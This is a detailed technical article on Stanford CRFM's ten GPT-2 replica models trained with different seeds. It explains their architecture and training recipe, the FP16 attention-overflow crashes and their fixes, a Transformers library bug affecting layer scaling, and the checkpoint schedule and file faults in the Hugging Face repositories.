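# Stanford's GPT-2 replicas: ten retrained models with different random seeds and saved checkpoints

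## What are the Stanford GPT-2 replicas?

The Stanford GPT-2 replicas are ten language models that researchers at Stanford University trained in 2021, using the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019. Five are the size of GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and five are the size of GPT-2 medium, with 355 million. The researchers trained all ten on the same public collection of web text. Within each size, the runs were meant to differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The team also saved about 600 copies of each model during training so that other people can follow each run from start to finish.

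Siddharth Karamcheti, Laurel Orr and colleagues announced the models for Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) in August 2021, under the title *Mistral – A Journey towards Reproducible Language Model Training*. Mistral is the codebase they wrote to train the models, and it is unrelated to the company Mistral AI.

### Why the team trained them

By 2021, several companies had trained far larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-3. CRFM objected that, as far as its team knew, many of these companies had not released their training code, their data or full details of how they had built the models. Outsiders could query some of the models but could not repeat the work. CRFM praised EleutherAI, a grass-roots research group that had already published open models, but thought such efforts aimed to produce a usable model, whereas CRFM wanted to study how training produces a model.

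The team wanted code that a lawyer or a political scientist could read and run, that a researcher could change within a day to test an idea, and that kept every important training setting visible so that others could repeat a run. It did not aim for the biggest model or the fastest code. Writing everything from scratch would have taken too much work to maintain. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM was fast but hard to modify, and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo was changing quickly and relied on Google's TPU chips. The team chose Transformers, Hugging Face's open-source library, because most language researchers already knew it.

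This was somewhat risky. Most of the team's colleagues used Transformers to adapt or evaluate finished models, and the team knew of nobody who had used it to train a large model from scratch. Some early runs crashed because numbers inside the model grew too large for their 16-bit format. Stanford NLP's *Differences between Mistral and Hugging Face*, part of the project's documentation, briefly describes the fix, which the team also shared with Hugging Face.

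CRFM published the code, the ten models, and its training logs, including those of the failed runs. It asked for research on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and evaluation, particularly on the effects of randomness and on learning dynamics (how a model changes as it trains).

### The parts of a GPT-2 model

GPT-2 is a transformer, a kind of neural network that takes text and gives a probability for every possible next token. **Tokens** are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. The replicas share OpenAI's vocabulary, so a sentence breaks into the same tokens for a replica as for OpenAI's GPT-2. The sample code in the project's README, *Mistral*, loads OpenAI's GPT-2 tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and then a Stanford model.

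The model first looks up each token in a learned table to get its **embedding**, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 1,024 in medium. The length of this list is the model's width. A second table has a list for each of the 1,024 positions a token can occupy, and the model adds the position's list to the token's embedding. The sum is the start of the **residual stream**, a running list of numbers for each token that every later part of the model adds to.

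GPT-2 small has 12 layers and medium has 24. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An **attention head** moves information between tokens. For each token, it scores that token and every earlier one by taking a dot product, which means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and summing the products. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the residual stream. The dot product overflowed in the runs that crashed.

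The MLP works on one token at a time. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write it as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x + b_{in}) + b_{out}$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at one token after normalization, the $W$s are learned matrices and the $b$s learned offsets. The function $\sigma$ is the GELU, $\sigma(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution; it leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. A **neuron** is one hidden unit of this block. Neuron $j$ has its own row of input weights, and its activation on a token is the single number

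$$\sigma(w_{in}^{j} \cdot x + b_{in}^{j}).$$

The neuron then adds its output weights, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. One can therefore study both which tokens give a neuron a high activation and how a high activation affects the rest of the model.

Before each attention or MLP block, **layer norm** subtracts the mean of the residual stream's entries at a token, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Without this step, the blocks would receive numbers of very different sizes as successive layers added to the stream.

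The last layer's output passes through one more layer norm and then an output matrix, which produces a score, or **logit**, for each of the 50,257 tokens. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The **loss** on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and training lowers the average loss. A model that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8. Stanford NLP's *Training* includes the log of a demonstration run whose first recorded loss is 11.0, about what one expects from weights that are still random.

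### The ten models

The README lists a name and a seed for each run. Within each size, the names begin with the letters A to E, and the short names used here follow that order. The lettering comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who identify Alias as small-a and Arwen as medium-a.

| Short name | Project name | Seed | Layers | Heads per layer | Width | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small-a | Alias | 21 | 12 | 12 | 768 | 124M |
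| small-b | Battlestar | 49 | 12 | 12 | 768 | 124M |
| small-c | Caprica | 81 | 12 | 12 | 768 | 124M |
| small-d | Darkmatter | 343 | 12 | 12 | 768 | 124M |
| small-e | Expanse | 777 | 12 | 12 | 768 | 124M |
| medium-a | Arwen | 21 | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 355M |
| medium-b | Beren | 49 | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 355M |
| medium-c | Celebrimbor | 81 | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 355M |
| medium-d | Durin | 343 | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 355M |
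| medium-e | Eowyn | 777 | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 355M |

Each MLP has four times as many neurons as the model's width. A small model has 3,072 neurons per layer and 36,864 in total, and a medium model has 4,096 per layer and 98,304 in total. Although small-a and medium-a share seed 21, they cannot have the same starting weights because their matrices have different shapes.

Gurnee and colleagues list 160 million and 410 million parameters for the same models, probably because they count the output matrix separately. GPT-2 uses one table both to turn tokens into embeddings and to produce logits, and the usual count includes it once. The table holds 50,257 × 768 numbers, or 38.6 million, in the small model and 51.5 million in the medium model. Counting it twice raises the totals from 124 million to 163 million and from 355 million to 406 million, which match the published figures when rounded to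 two significant figures. This explanation also fits how Gurnee and colleagues prepared the models, since they adjusted the output matrix by itself before their analysis and so needed a separate copy of it.

Stanford CRFM's *Model Card for alias-gpt2-small-x21*, the card for small-a, lists GPT-2 as the "parent model", which might suggest that the replica was fine-tuned from OpenAI's weights. The replicas have GPT-2's architecture and vocabulary, but each started training from random weights. Under training data and training procedure, the card has only "More information needed", so the training details have to come from other sources.

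### The training recipe

A training step is one update of the model's weights. The model processes a batch of text, and the training code calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. CRFM trained every replica for 400,000 steps. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained their own GPT-2 small models with the Mistral code and reported its default batch as 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens each.

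The log of Stanford NLP's demonstration run from June 2021 shows the same batch size of 512 sequences. That run used a small Wikipedia corpus and is not one of the ten, but its settings are those of GPT-2 small at full length. A single graphics processor handled four sequences at a time and accumulated the results of 128 rounds before each update. After 100 steps, the estimated time for the remaining 399,900 was 4,789 hours, or about 200 days. Spreading each batch over many processors reduces the training time, and much of the team's engineering went into making that work.

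The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, rises linearly to 0.0006 over the first 4,000 steps, called the warm-up, and then falls linearly over the remaining steps. Warm-up is common for transformers because large updates to a model with nearly random weights can disrupt its training. Weight decay and dropout help prevent overfitting, the tendency of a model to memorize its training text. Weight decay, set to 0.1 in the log, pulls weights towards zero unless the training data keep pushing them away. Dropout, which is 0.1 according to Gurnee and colleagues, sets a different random tenth of certain values inside the model to zero each time during training, so that the model cannot rely too heavily on any one of them.

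The learning rate and weight decay here come from the log for the small models. CRFM reports 400,000 steps for both sizes, and the calculations below assume that the medium models used the same batch size as the small ones.

One step then covers 512 × 1,024 = 524,288 tokens, and 400,000 steps cover about 210 billion. CRFM's announcement has no token count for OpenWebText, the training corpus, but it is usually estimated at about 9 billion tokens. At that size, each replica would have gone through the whole corpus roughly 23 times (26 times at 8 billion tokens, 21 at 10 billion).

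### OpenWebText and OpenAI's own release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a corpus of web pages from Reddit links that other users had rated well enough. It never released the corpus. CRFM trained its replicas on Hugging Face's copy of OpenWebText, a public imitation built from Reddit links in much the same way but containing a different set of documents. A replica is therefore a new model with GPT-2's design and similar training text, and there is no reason to expect it to reproduce OpenAI's weights or exact predictions.

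OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, which NVIDIA's *GPT-2* lists as 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI published only the final weights from one training run for each size, so its release alone cannot show which features of the model would also appear in a run with a different seed. CRFM did not replicate the two largest sizes.

### Checkpoints and seeds

A **checkpoint** is a copy of all of a model's weights at a given training step. Anyone can load one and run it like a finished model, so a series of checkpoints lets an experimenter study when during training an ability or neuron appeared. The README lists checkpoints closer together early in a run, when a model changes fastest. The checkpoint at step 400,000 is the finished replica.

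A **random seed** is the starting number for the formula a computer uses to produce "random" numbers, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Training uses these numbers to set the starting weights, shuffle the order of the text and choose which values dropout sets to zero. Any of these could make two replicas turn out differently, but it is not obvious which of them the seed changed in these runs.

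The starting weights certainly differed. Gurnee and colleagues say the five models of each size came from five random initializations. There is good but indirect evidence that the order of the training text differed too. The sample settings in Stanford NLP's *Configuration* have one seed, 21, and no separate seed for the data, and the log from June 2021 also has only one. Hugging Face's training code later gained a separate data seed, but according to a passage of its documentation quoted in the forum thread *If I specify the set_seed in the trainer utility*, the data order follows the main seed unless the user sets a data seed. Kallini and colleagues report that the seed affected both the starting weights and the shuffling in their own Mistral runs.

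Mistral's source code contains a shuffling routine that takes a seed, as shown in Stanford NLP's *Source code for src.corpora.tokenization_utils*. This is weak evidence about how the replicas were trained in 2021, because this version of the code may well be newer than they are. It relies on a data-loading package that the README pairs with version 1.11 of PyTorch, the software underneath Transformers, while CRFM was still writing about version 1.9 when it announced the models.

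None of these documents mentions the seed's effect on dropout. A single seed for the whole program would normally control dropout too, so the safest reading is that the starting weights, the order of the training text and dropout all varied together across replicas. A difference between small-a and small-b could therefore come from any of the three, and these causes can't be separated using the ten runs.

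Because the models start from different weights, the fifth neuron in the third layer of small-a has no special relation to the fifth neuron in the third layer of small-b. GPT-2's design doesn't tie particular neurons to particular jobs, and swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, wouldn't change any prediction. If both models learned a neuron with the same job, it could be anywhere in either model, so a researcher has to look for the match by comparing what the neurons do on the same text.

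## Why did the training runs crash, and what stopped it?

The early runs crashed because some dot products in the attention heads grew too large for 16-bit numbers. The team adopted two fixes from other groups' code, computing the attention scores in 32-bit numbers and dividing them by the layer number. The division changes the attention formula, so a replica gives wrong predictions if it is run with the standard one.

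### Training in 16 bits

A floating-point number works like scientific notation: some of its bits hold the digits, and others, the exponent, hold the size. The 32-bit format, FP32, reaches about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Numbers half as long take half the memory, and graphics processors multiply them faster, but they have less room for both digits and size. The 16-bit format in the runs that crashed, FP16, has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits. Its largest value is

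$$(2 - 2^{-10}) \times 2^{15} = 65{,}504.$$

Results beyond that limit become infinity (an overflow), and positive numbers below about 0.00000003 become zero (an underflow).

Mixed-precision training usually does most of its arithmetic in a 16-bit format and keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32, according to *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025). The master copy is needed because updates are small. The next FP16 number above 1 is about 1.001, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 stored in FP16 would leave it unchanged. The software chooses a format for each kind of operation in advance, using 16 bits for matrix multiplication, and doesn't redo an operation in 32 bits when a result overflows.

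The sample commands in *Mistral*, the project's README, switch on FP16. Training in FP16 usually needs some protection against underflow, because many gradients (the numbers that show how each weight affects the loss) are tiny, and the standard protection is loss scaling. The training code multiplies the loss by a large factor $S$ before it calculates the gradients, which makes every gradient $S$ times larger, and then divides the gradients by $S$ in FP32 before updating the weights. FP16 would round a gradient of 0.00000001 to zero, but with $S$ = 65,536 the gradient becomes about 0.00066, which FP16 can represent.

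The best $S$ changes during a run, so dynamic loss scaling adjusts it automatically. If any gradient is infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of undefined arithmetic such as infinity divided by infinity), the code skips that update and typically halves $S$. After many updates without this problem, it doubles $S$. This keeps $S$ close to the highest value that doesn't produce infinities or NaNs.

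### How the team traced the crashes

Stanford CRFM had expected some instability. Researchers already knew that transformers need a warm-up, and the GPT-3 paper described training very large models with small batches at first and gradually increasing the batch size. CRFM's runs crashed even though its models were much smaller and it used the usual learning-rate schedule, with settings from papers and public code.

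Early on, the team had built logging that recorded, for each run, the size of the activations in every layer, the loss, the size of the gradients before and after clipping (capping them at a maximum), and the time each part took. The logs from some runs showed attention scores growing until they overflowed in FP16. This happened at different points in different runs, and it got worse as the models got larger. The team searched its own code for mistakes, and other groups at Stanford could not find an obvious one either. The team knew only that the model trained in full 32-bit precision and frequently failed without it.

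The comparison is good evidence that the number format caused the crashes, but it doesn't explain why the scores grew so large. People outside the team mostly suggested changing the hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. The team tried different learning rates, weight decay values, and beta values for Adam, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square, and the two beta values control how quickly old steps fade from these averages. None of the changes worked. CRFM did not list the values it tried, so it is hard to say how thorough the search was. It noted that published settings carry over badly from one codebase to another, because implementations differ in details such as whether they scale before or after the dot product.

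The team then read other people's code. It found nothing obvious in GPT-Neo, but GPT-Neo imported its attention code from Mesh-TensorFlow, a library for training models across many chips. There the team found an option, on by default, that computed the attention dot product in FP32. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM also switched to FP32 for this step, and it divided each key vector by the layer's number.

CRFM did not object to either remedy, but it was concerned that they were recorded in the code of a few projects, where the next group to hit the same crash might never look. It noted that the GPT-3 paper did not give the precision that OpenAI had trained with.

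### How one score can ruin a run

The two lists of numbers in an attention head's dot product are the **query** of one token and the **key** of the same or an earlier token. In all ten replicas these lists have 64 entries, because 768 divided by 12 heads and 1,024 divided by 16 heads both give 64. The score between the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{m=1}^{64} q_{im}\,k_{jm}$$

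and the softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{ij'}}}.$$

Dividing by the square root of 64 keeps the scores from growing with the length of the lists. But the ordinary GPT-2 attention code, which appears in Hugging Face's *Update modeling_gpt2.py*, divides only after adding up the products, so the undivided sum has to fit in the number format.

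Suppose all 64 entries of a query and a key equal 32. Their dot product is 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536, just past the FP16 limit, so it is stored as infinity. Dividing by 8 still leaves infinity. The softmax then has infinity in both its numerator and denominator, which gives NaN. The head adds the NaN to the residual stream, and it spreads through the later layers to the average loss and then the gradients. A negative overflow doesn't cause this, because $e^{-\infty}$ is zero and the token gets no weight.

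Real queries and keys have both positive and negative entries, so many of the products cancel and a sum this large is unusual. But a model uses billions of scores in each training step, and one bad score is enough to spoil the step. A sequence of 1,024 tokens has 524,800 pairs of a token with itself or an earlier one. With 144 heads and 512 sequences per step, a small model uses about 39 billion scores. A medium model, with 384 heads, uses about 103 billion if its batch is the same size. The larger number of scores might partly explain why larger models crashed more often, although their scores may also have been larger.

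Loss scaling could not save these runs because it applies the factor $S$ to the loss, after the model has already computed the attention scores. When a score overflows, the code skips the update and halves $S$, which changes neither the weights nor the scores. The next batch has different text and may not overflow. If the large scores persist, however, the code keeps skipping updates and $S$ falls towards zero.

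### Computing the scores in 32 bits

The team adopted both remedies. Stanford NLP describes the first change as reordering the attention calculation and "upcasting" it, which means converting 16-bit numbers to 32-bit ones. The code converts the queries and keys to FP32, divides the keys by 8 before taking the dot product, and computes the softmax, also in FP32. It then converts the resulting weights, which all lie between 0 and 1, back to 16 bits for the rest of the calculation.

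In the example, scaling first reduces the key's entries from 32 to 4, and the sum becomes 64 × 32 × 4 = 8,192, which would fit even in FP16. Reordering alone raises the largest safe raw dot product eightfold, from 65,504 to 524,032. The limit in FP32 is so much higher that the order hardly matters, and the reordering is an extra precaution. Using FP32 takes some extra memory and time, since one of the most frequent operations in the model now uses numbers twice as long.

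Because $(q \cdot k)/8$ equals $q \cdot (k/8)$, this change does not alter the function the model computes, apart from rounding. A user can switch it on or off for a finished model and expect nearly identical predictions.

### Dividing by the layer number

With the second change, the score in layer $\ell$ becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{8\,\ell}$$

where $\ell$ runs from 1 to 12 in the small models and from 1 to 24 in the medium ones. The example's score of 8,192 falls to about 683 in the twelfth layer. CRFM took the idea from Megatron-LM, where it keeps the key vectors from getting long enough to cause an overflow in the dot product.

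Once the dot product runs in FP32, there is no obvious need for this protection. CRFM reported no runs with only one of the two changes, so its account doesn't show whether layer scaling helped beyond what upcasting did. Layer scaling may have helped training in another way. At the start of a run, it makes the scores in deep layers smaller, so attention there spreads more evenly over the earlier tokens.

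Unlike the upcasting, the layer scaling changes the function the model computes. The softmax depends on the differences between scores, and dividing the scores shrinks those differences. If a head in layer 12 of a finished small replica gives two tokens scores of 2 and 0 after layer scaling, their attention weights are 88% and 12%. If the same model is loaded without the scaling, the scores become 24 and 0, and the head puts practically all of its attention on one token. Nothing changes in layer 1, but the same pair of scores would give 98% and 2% in layer 2, and the error grows with depth. Training adjusted every later weight to the softer attention, so the predictions are wrong even though all the weights loaded correctly.

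Multiplying the layer number back in after the dot product, once the scores are in FP32, would avoid the problem. Megatron-LM's published code does this, so its division is purely a numerical safeguard. Mistral does not undo the division.

Dividing all the key weights and offsets in layer $\ell$ by $\ell$ gives exactly the same scores under the standard formula, so anyone could convert a replica into an ordinary GPT-2 model that needs no special option. The layer scaling therefore doesn't let a replica compute anything that OpenAI's design could not, but it does affect training, since a given update to the key weights changes the scores less in deeper layers.

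### Loading a replica with the right formula

Hugging Face's Transformers library has an option for each change. According to its GPT-2 documentation, `reorder_and_upcast_attn` scales the keys before computing the dot product and softmax in FP32, and `scale_attn_by_inverse_layer_idx` adds the division by the layer number. Both are off by default, as OpenAI's GPT-2 requires. The documentation gives the layer factor as "1 / layer_idx + 1", but this should be read as 1 / (layer_idx + 1), because the code counts layers from zero.

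Stanford CRFM's published configuration file for medium-c sets both switches to true. The library reads this file when it loads the model, so users normally don't have to set them. CRFM built both changes into the code it used for all ten models, so the other nine files should have the same values, but checking them before an experiment takes only a moment.

The library has not always applied the layer scaling, even when the configuration enabled it. According to an older edition of Hugging Face's documentation, the feature at first worked only in the PyTorch version of the model, so the TensorFlow version would have ignored it. A more serious fault came to light in March 2026. The library had silently dropped the scaling whenever GPT-2 used one of two faster attention routines, either SDPA (scaled dot-product attention), which is built into PyTorch, or FlashAttention, which computes attention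 in blocks to save memory. Hugging Face's *Fix GPT2 attention scaling ignored in SDPA/FlashAttention* corrected this.

The correction does not give the date when the fault began. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, a user reported that a small GPT-2 model gave different outputs from version 4.42 of the library onwards. Another participant suspected that SDPA had become the default, and going back to the older "eager" routine solved the problem. The user's model had no layer scaling and its outputs had changed for a different reason, so the thread only helps date the new default. If the fault arrived with that default, anyone who loaded a replica in the ordinary way between June 2024 and March 2026 probably ran it with the wrong attention formula. In the last layer of a medium model, the scores would have been 24 times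 too large.

Anyone using the replicas should therefore install a corrected version or select eager attention, and check which version produced any result from those two years. The neuron study by Gurnee and colleagues appeared in January 2024, before version 4.42, so this change cannot have affected it.

### Runs that finished with low loss scales

With both changes, the team could train GPT-2 small and medium reliably on different numbers of GPUs. But Stanford CRFM was still unhappy that some of the finished runs had noticeably lower loss scales than others. The team thought this might be a sign of "structural flaws" in those runs.

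The loss scale $S$ can help diagnose a run because the code lowers it only after finding infinities or NaNs. A run that settles at a low $S$ keeps overflowing at higher scales that don't cause overflow in other runs, which suggests that some of its gradients are unusually large. A low $S$ can also make more small gradients round to zero. If one run settles at 65,536 and another at 1,024 (invented figures), the smallest gradient that survives in the second run is 64 times larger than in the first.

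This doesn't prove that these runs produced worse models. CRFM did not know whether other groups' models had the same trait, or whether it would matter to someone using the models. The training logs it released include the loss scales, so others could investigate. The issue affects any comparison between replicas, because researchers treat the five models of one size as equally good samples of what GPT-2 training produces. If one run was less numerically stable, some of its model's differences from the others could come from FP16 arithmetic and would disappear with a better number format.

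### What later research found

CRFM left open whether bfloat16, a different 16-bit format, would remove the problem, whether 8-bit training was possible, and whether a change in the model's design could prevent the overflow without hurting performance. There has been progress on all three questions since 2021.

Bfloat16 (BF16) has eight exponent bits, like FP32, but only seven bits for the digits. It covers almost the same range as FP32, so it can represent a dot product of 65,536. The team knew this in 2021, but the software and hardware it had started with did not support the format. According to *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), teams that trained large language models found FP16 much less stable than BF16, even with loss scaling and other techniques. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) used BF16 as the baseline for evaluating 8-bit methods.

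However, BF16 gets its range by storing fewer digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so rounding can move a score by up to 0.0625 and change the ratio between two attention weights by about 6%. The errors are larger for larger scores. This is presumably why some code for BF16 training still computes the scores in FP32. A copy on Hugging Face of the code for MT3, a music transcription model from Google, has an option to do this to avoid numerical problems with BF16. The 2026 documentation for MaxText, Google's open-source code for training large models, also included a switch for computing the product of queries and keys in 32 bits.

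Rounding can also ruin a GPT-2 run. *To FP8 and Back Again* used nanoGPT, a popular open-source program for training GPT-2, to compare BF16 with TF32, a format with the same range but more digits. BF16 caused instability even though the runs covered only 5% of the normal training length. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* examines a related failure, in which the loss suddenly explodes when a model trains with FlashAttention in low precision. According to the paper, this happens when representations inside the attention mechanism become very similar and rounding errors also lean in one direction, so that they add up over time. CRFM's runs crashed because numbers were too large for the format, but these failures come from lost digits in numbers that fit. Switching to BF16 would probably have stopped the 2021 crashes, but it would not have protected the runs from every numerical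 problem.

Training in 8 bits is also possible. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* introduced a method that trained a large image-and-text model with 8-bit integers and came within 0.1 percentage points of BF16 on image classification. An 8-bit floating-point method that used a single scale for each whole table of weights or activations diverged for large models. Newer methods give each small block its own scale, so one extreme value no longer reduces the precision of all the others in the table. As of mid-2025, according to *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (2025), developers still typically pretrained models in 16 or 32 bits, but DeepSeek-V3, Cohere's Command A and Meta's Llama 4 had all used 8-bit floating-point numbers. Cohere, which was training a far larger model than CRFM's in a newer format,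 still kept higher precision for some operations, including attention, the part of the calculation that had failed for CRFM.

The most direct fix in the model's design is to stop the queries and keys from growing. Query-key normalization does this by applying layer norm to both before the dot product. Ignoring the learned scale, each list of 64 numbers then has a length of 8, so the dot product can't exceed 64 and the score can't exceed 8. Another method caps the scores smoothly, and MaxText also has a setting for that.

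*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines why such measures are necessary. Teams had reported instabilities in large models that did not appear in small ones with the same settings, which made the causes expensive to investigate. The researchers reproduced one of these instabilities, the growth of attention scores, in small models by raising the learning rate. The remedies that worked for large models, including query-key normalization, also worked in the small ones.

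The results from Wortsman and colleagues make it less surprising that models as small as CRFM's had trouble with large attention scores, but it is unclear whether the cause was the same. In their experiments, the learning rate was an important trigger, whereas CRFM tried other learning rates and still had crashes, and its models trained without trouble in FP32. Perhaps the scores in CRFM's runs grew large enough to overflow in FP16 but not to disrupt training in FP32. Testing this would require runs that change the learning rate and the number format separately while recording the largest attention score in each layer.

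## What was saved, and which files have known faults?

CRFM saved 609 checkpoints of each replica, and anyone can download one by specifying its run and step. For several months before June 2022, the default download for at least one medium model was a checkpoint from a quarter of the way through training. Researchers have also reported a problem with the checkpoints of medium-a, and one checkpoint of medium-b is inconsistent with those of the other runs.

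### The checkpoint schedule

The table follows the schedule in *Mistral*, the project's README. The last column multiplies each interval by the 524,288 tokens in a batch.

| Steps | Interval | Checkpoints | Training text per interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 10 steps | 11 | 5 million tokens |
| 150 to 2,000 | 50 steps | 38 | 26 million tokens |
| 2,100 to 20,000 | 100 steps | 180 | 52 million tokens |
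| 21,000 to 400,000 | 1,000 steps | 380 | 524 million tokens |

The total of 609 includes step 0, the untrained model with random starting weights. CRFM's README gives the total as 600, and its announcement gives both "600+" and 610. These figures probably refer to the same set of checkpoints, rounded differently, though 610 could include an extra copy from the end of the run.

The last column should apply to both sizes. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025), a study of how models' predictions change during training, gives about 0.5 million tokens per step for both the small and medium replicas.

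Just over half of the checkpoints, 308 of 609, come before step 100,000, a quarter of the way through a run. Of these, 229 come from the first 20,000 steps, or 5% of the run. If OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens, one pass through it takes about 17,000 steps, so about 200 checkpoints come before the training text starts to repeat and about 17 come from each later pass.

The uneven checkpoint spacing suits studies of early learning. Late in a run, anything that begins and ends within 1,000 steps can fall between two checkpoints. A plain average over all of a run's checkpoints is also skewed, because the first 5% of training gets 38% of the weight. Michaelov and colleagues avoided this by using checkpoints from 19 steps per run, most of them at about double the step number of the one before.

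There is no checkpoint between steps 0 and 10, but the weights barely move in that time. Going by the log for the small models, the learning rate rises by 0.00000015 per step during the warm-up. Adam usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, so the first ten updates together move it by less than 0.00001, while a typical starting weight in GPT-2 is around 0.02.

### How the files became public

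The complete set for all ten models takes up about 22 TB. In August 2021, CRFM thought it too expensive to host that much without limiting downloads, so it published a small subset and offered to share the rest on request, possibly by mailing external drives.

The rest followed within months on the Hugging Face Hub, a site that hosts models. Each replica has its own repository, a folder in which the version-control program Git records every change as a "commit". CRFM gave each checkpoint its own branch, a separately named version of the folder. Uploads to *arwen-gpt2-medium-x21*, Stanford CRFM's repository for medium-a, began by 15 December 2021. The team was uploading medium-e in late January 2022 and small-a, whose repository is *alias-gpt2-small-x21*, in early February.

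The upload history gives another way to count the checkpoints. In Stanford CRFM's *eowyn-gpt2-medium-x777*, the repository for medium-e, the team uploaded a checkpoint to the main branch, deleted it and uploaded the next. If it did this throughout, 609 checkpoints would take 609 uploads and 608 deletions. Adding one commit to create the repository and one final update gives 1,219, which matches the number of commits there.

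Medium-a also has 1,219 commits, but other repositories don't fit as well. Small-a has 1,208, including one for its model card, so by the same reasoning it can hold at most 603 checkpoints. Medium-c has 1,405, perhaps because the team repeated part of the upload. Anyone who needs every step of a run should check the list of branches first. The project's code also lists every model and step in `mistral_models.json`.

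The weights for all ten runs take about 3 TB, much less than the 22 TB total, at 261 MB per checkpoint for a small model and 735 MB for a medium one. Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* lists 1.8 GB for a small model and 4.9 GB for a medium one. These are probably the sizes of one checkpoint with everything that CRFM saved alongside it, since five runs of each size with 609 checkpoints would then come to between 20 and 22 TB, depending on the definition of a gigabyte. The weights for the 19 steps that Michaelov and colleagues used take only 5 GB for a small run.

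### Loading a chosen run and step

A repository's name combines the project's name for the run, the model's size and the seed. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the `revision` argument selects the branch. This code loads small-b at step 300,000:

```python
import transformers

run = "stanford-crfm/battlestar-gpt2-small-x49"
step = 300000

model = transformers.AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
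    run, revision=f"checkpoint-{step}", attn_implementation="eager"
).float()
tokenizer = transformers.AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
```

The "eager" setting avoids the faster attention routines that ignored the layer scaling in some versions of the library, and `.float()` converts the weights to 32 bits. Without `revision`, the library loads the main branch. Git users can also clone a single branch, but they need Git LFS, an extension that fetches large files. The README's Python example uses the repository name `eowyn-x777-checkpoint-400000`, which doesn't match this layout and may be left over from an earlier one.

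The configuration file, which contains the options for the attention formula, may differ between branches of the same run. On the main branches of small-a, medium-a and medium-e, the file dates from the upload of step 0. It dates from the upload of step 225,000 in Stanford CRFM's *celebrimbor-gpt2-medium-x81* (medium-c) and step 134,000 in Stanford CRFM's *beren-gpt2-medium-x49* (medium-b), so these two files apparently changed partway through the upload. The change may have been trivial, such as a different recorded version number, but if it involved the attention options, some branches would load with the wrong formula.

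### What else the repositories contain

The weights are saved as 16-bit floating-point (FP16) numbers. Small-a's file has about two bytes for each of its 124 million parameters, whereas the master copy that training updated had four. Near 0.02, neighbouring FP16 numbers are about 0.000015 apart, so a weight that moved by less than 0.00001 in the first ten steps may look identical at steps 0 and 10. This rounding has little effect on predictions, but it could mislead someone who measures how far individual weights moved between two early checkpoints.

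The repositories also contain some of the optimizer state, which Adam needs to continue a run. The full state consists of two running averages for every weight and a 32-bit master copy of the weights. DeepSpeed, the library that spread the training over many processors, splits this state into parts. The main branch of small-a has eight parts of 93.3 MB each, numbered 0 to 7. The full state needs 12 bytes per parameter, or about 1,493 MB, which would make 16 parts of this size. Half of the state therefore seems to be missing, probably because the run used 16 processors on two machines and Stanford CRFM uploaded the files from only one of them.

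The intermediate branches may have no optimizer state. Medium-c's final weights were already on its main branch when a later update added the optimizer-state folder, so the ordinary uploads seem to have left it out. Anyone who wants to resume training from an intermediate step, for example to see whether a run would take the same path again, should check for these files first. Even with a complete optimizer state, the continuation would not be exact. Small-a's main branch has no saved random-number generator state, so dropout would zero different values in a resumed run.

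The optimizer files include the loss scaler, so checking them is one way to investigate CRFM's worry that some runs ended with unusually low loss scales. Each checkpoint also comes with a file of training settings and a `trainer_state.json` file, where Transformers records the current step and the training loss history. CRFM's separately published training logs have more detail. None of these files includes the training text.

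### The main branches before June 2022

From 31 January to 20 June 2022, the main branch of medium-e held the checkpoint from step 99,000 instead of step 400,000. This happened because Stanford CRFM uploaded the checkpoints in alphabetical order, which puts 10,000 before 2,000 and 99,000 last. CRFM replaced the checkpoint in a commit called "update to 400k steps".

Anyone who loaded medium-e between those dates without choosing a branch almost certainly got a model a quarter of the way through training, when the learning rate was still about three quarters of its peak. During the upload, the main branch held whichever checkpoint the team had added last. For a time on 26 January, for example, that was step 16,600.

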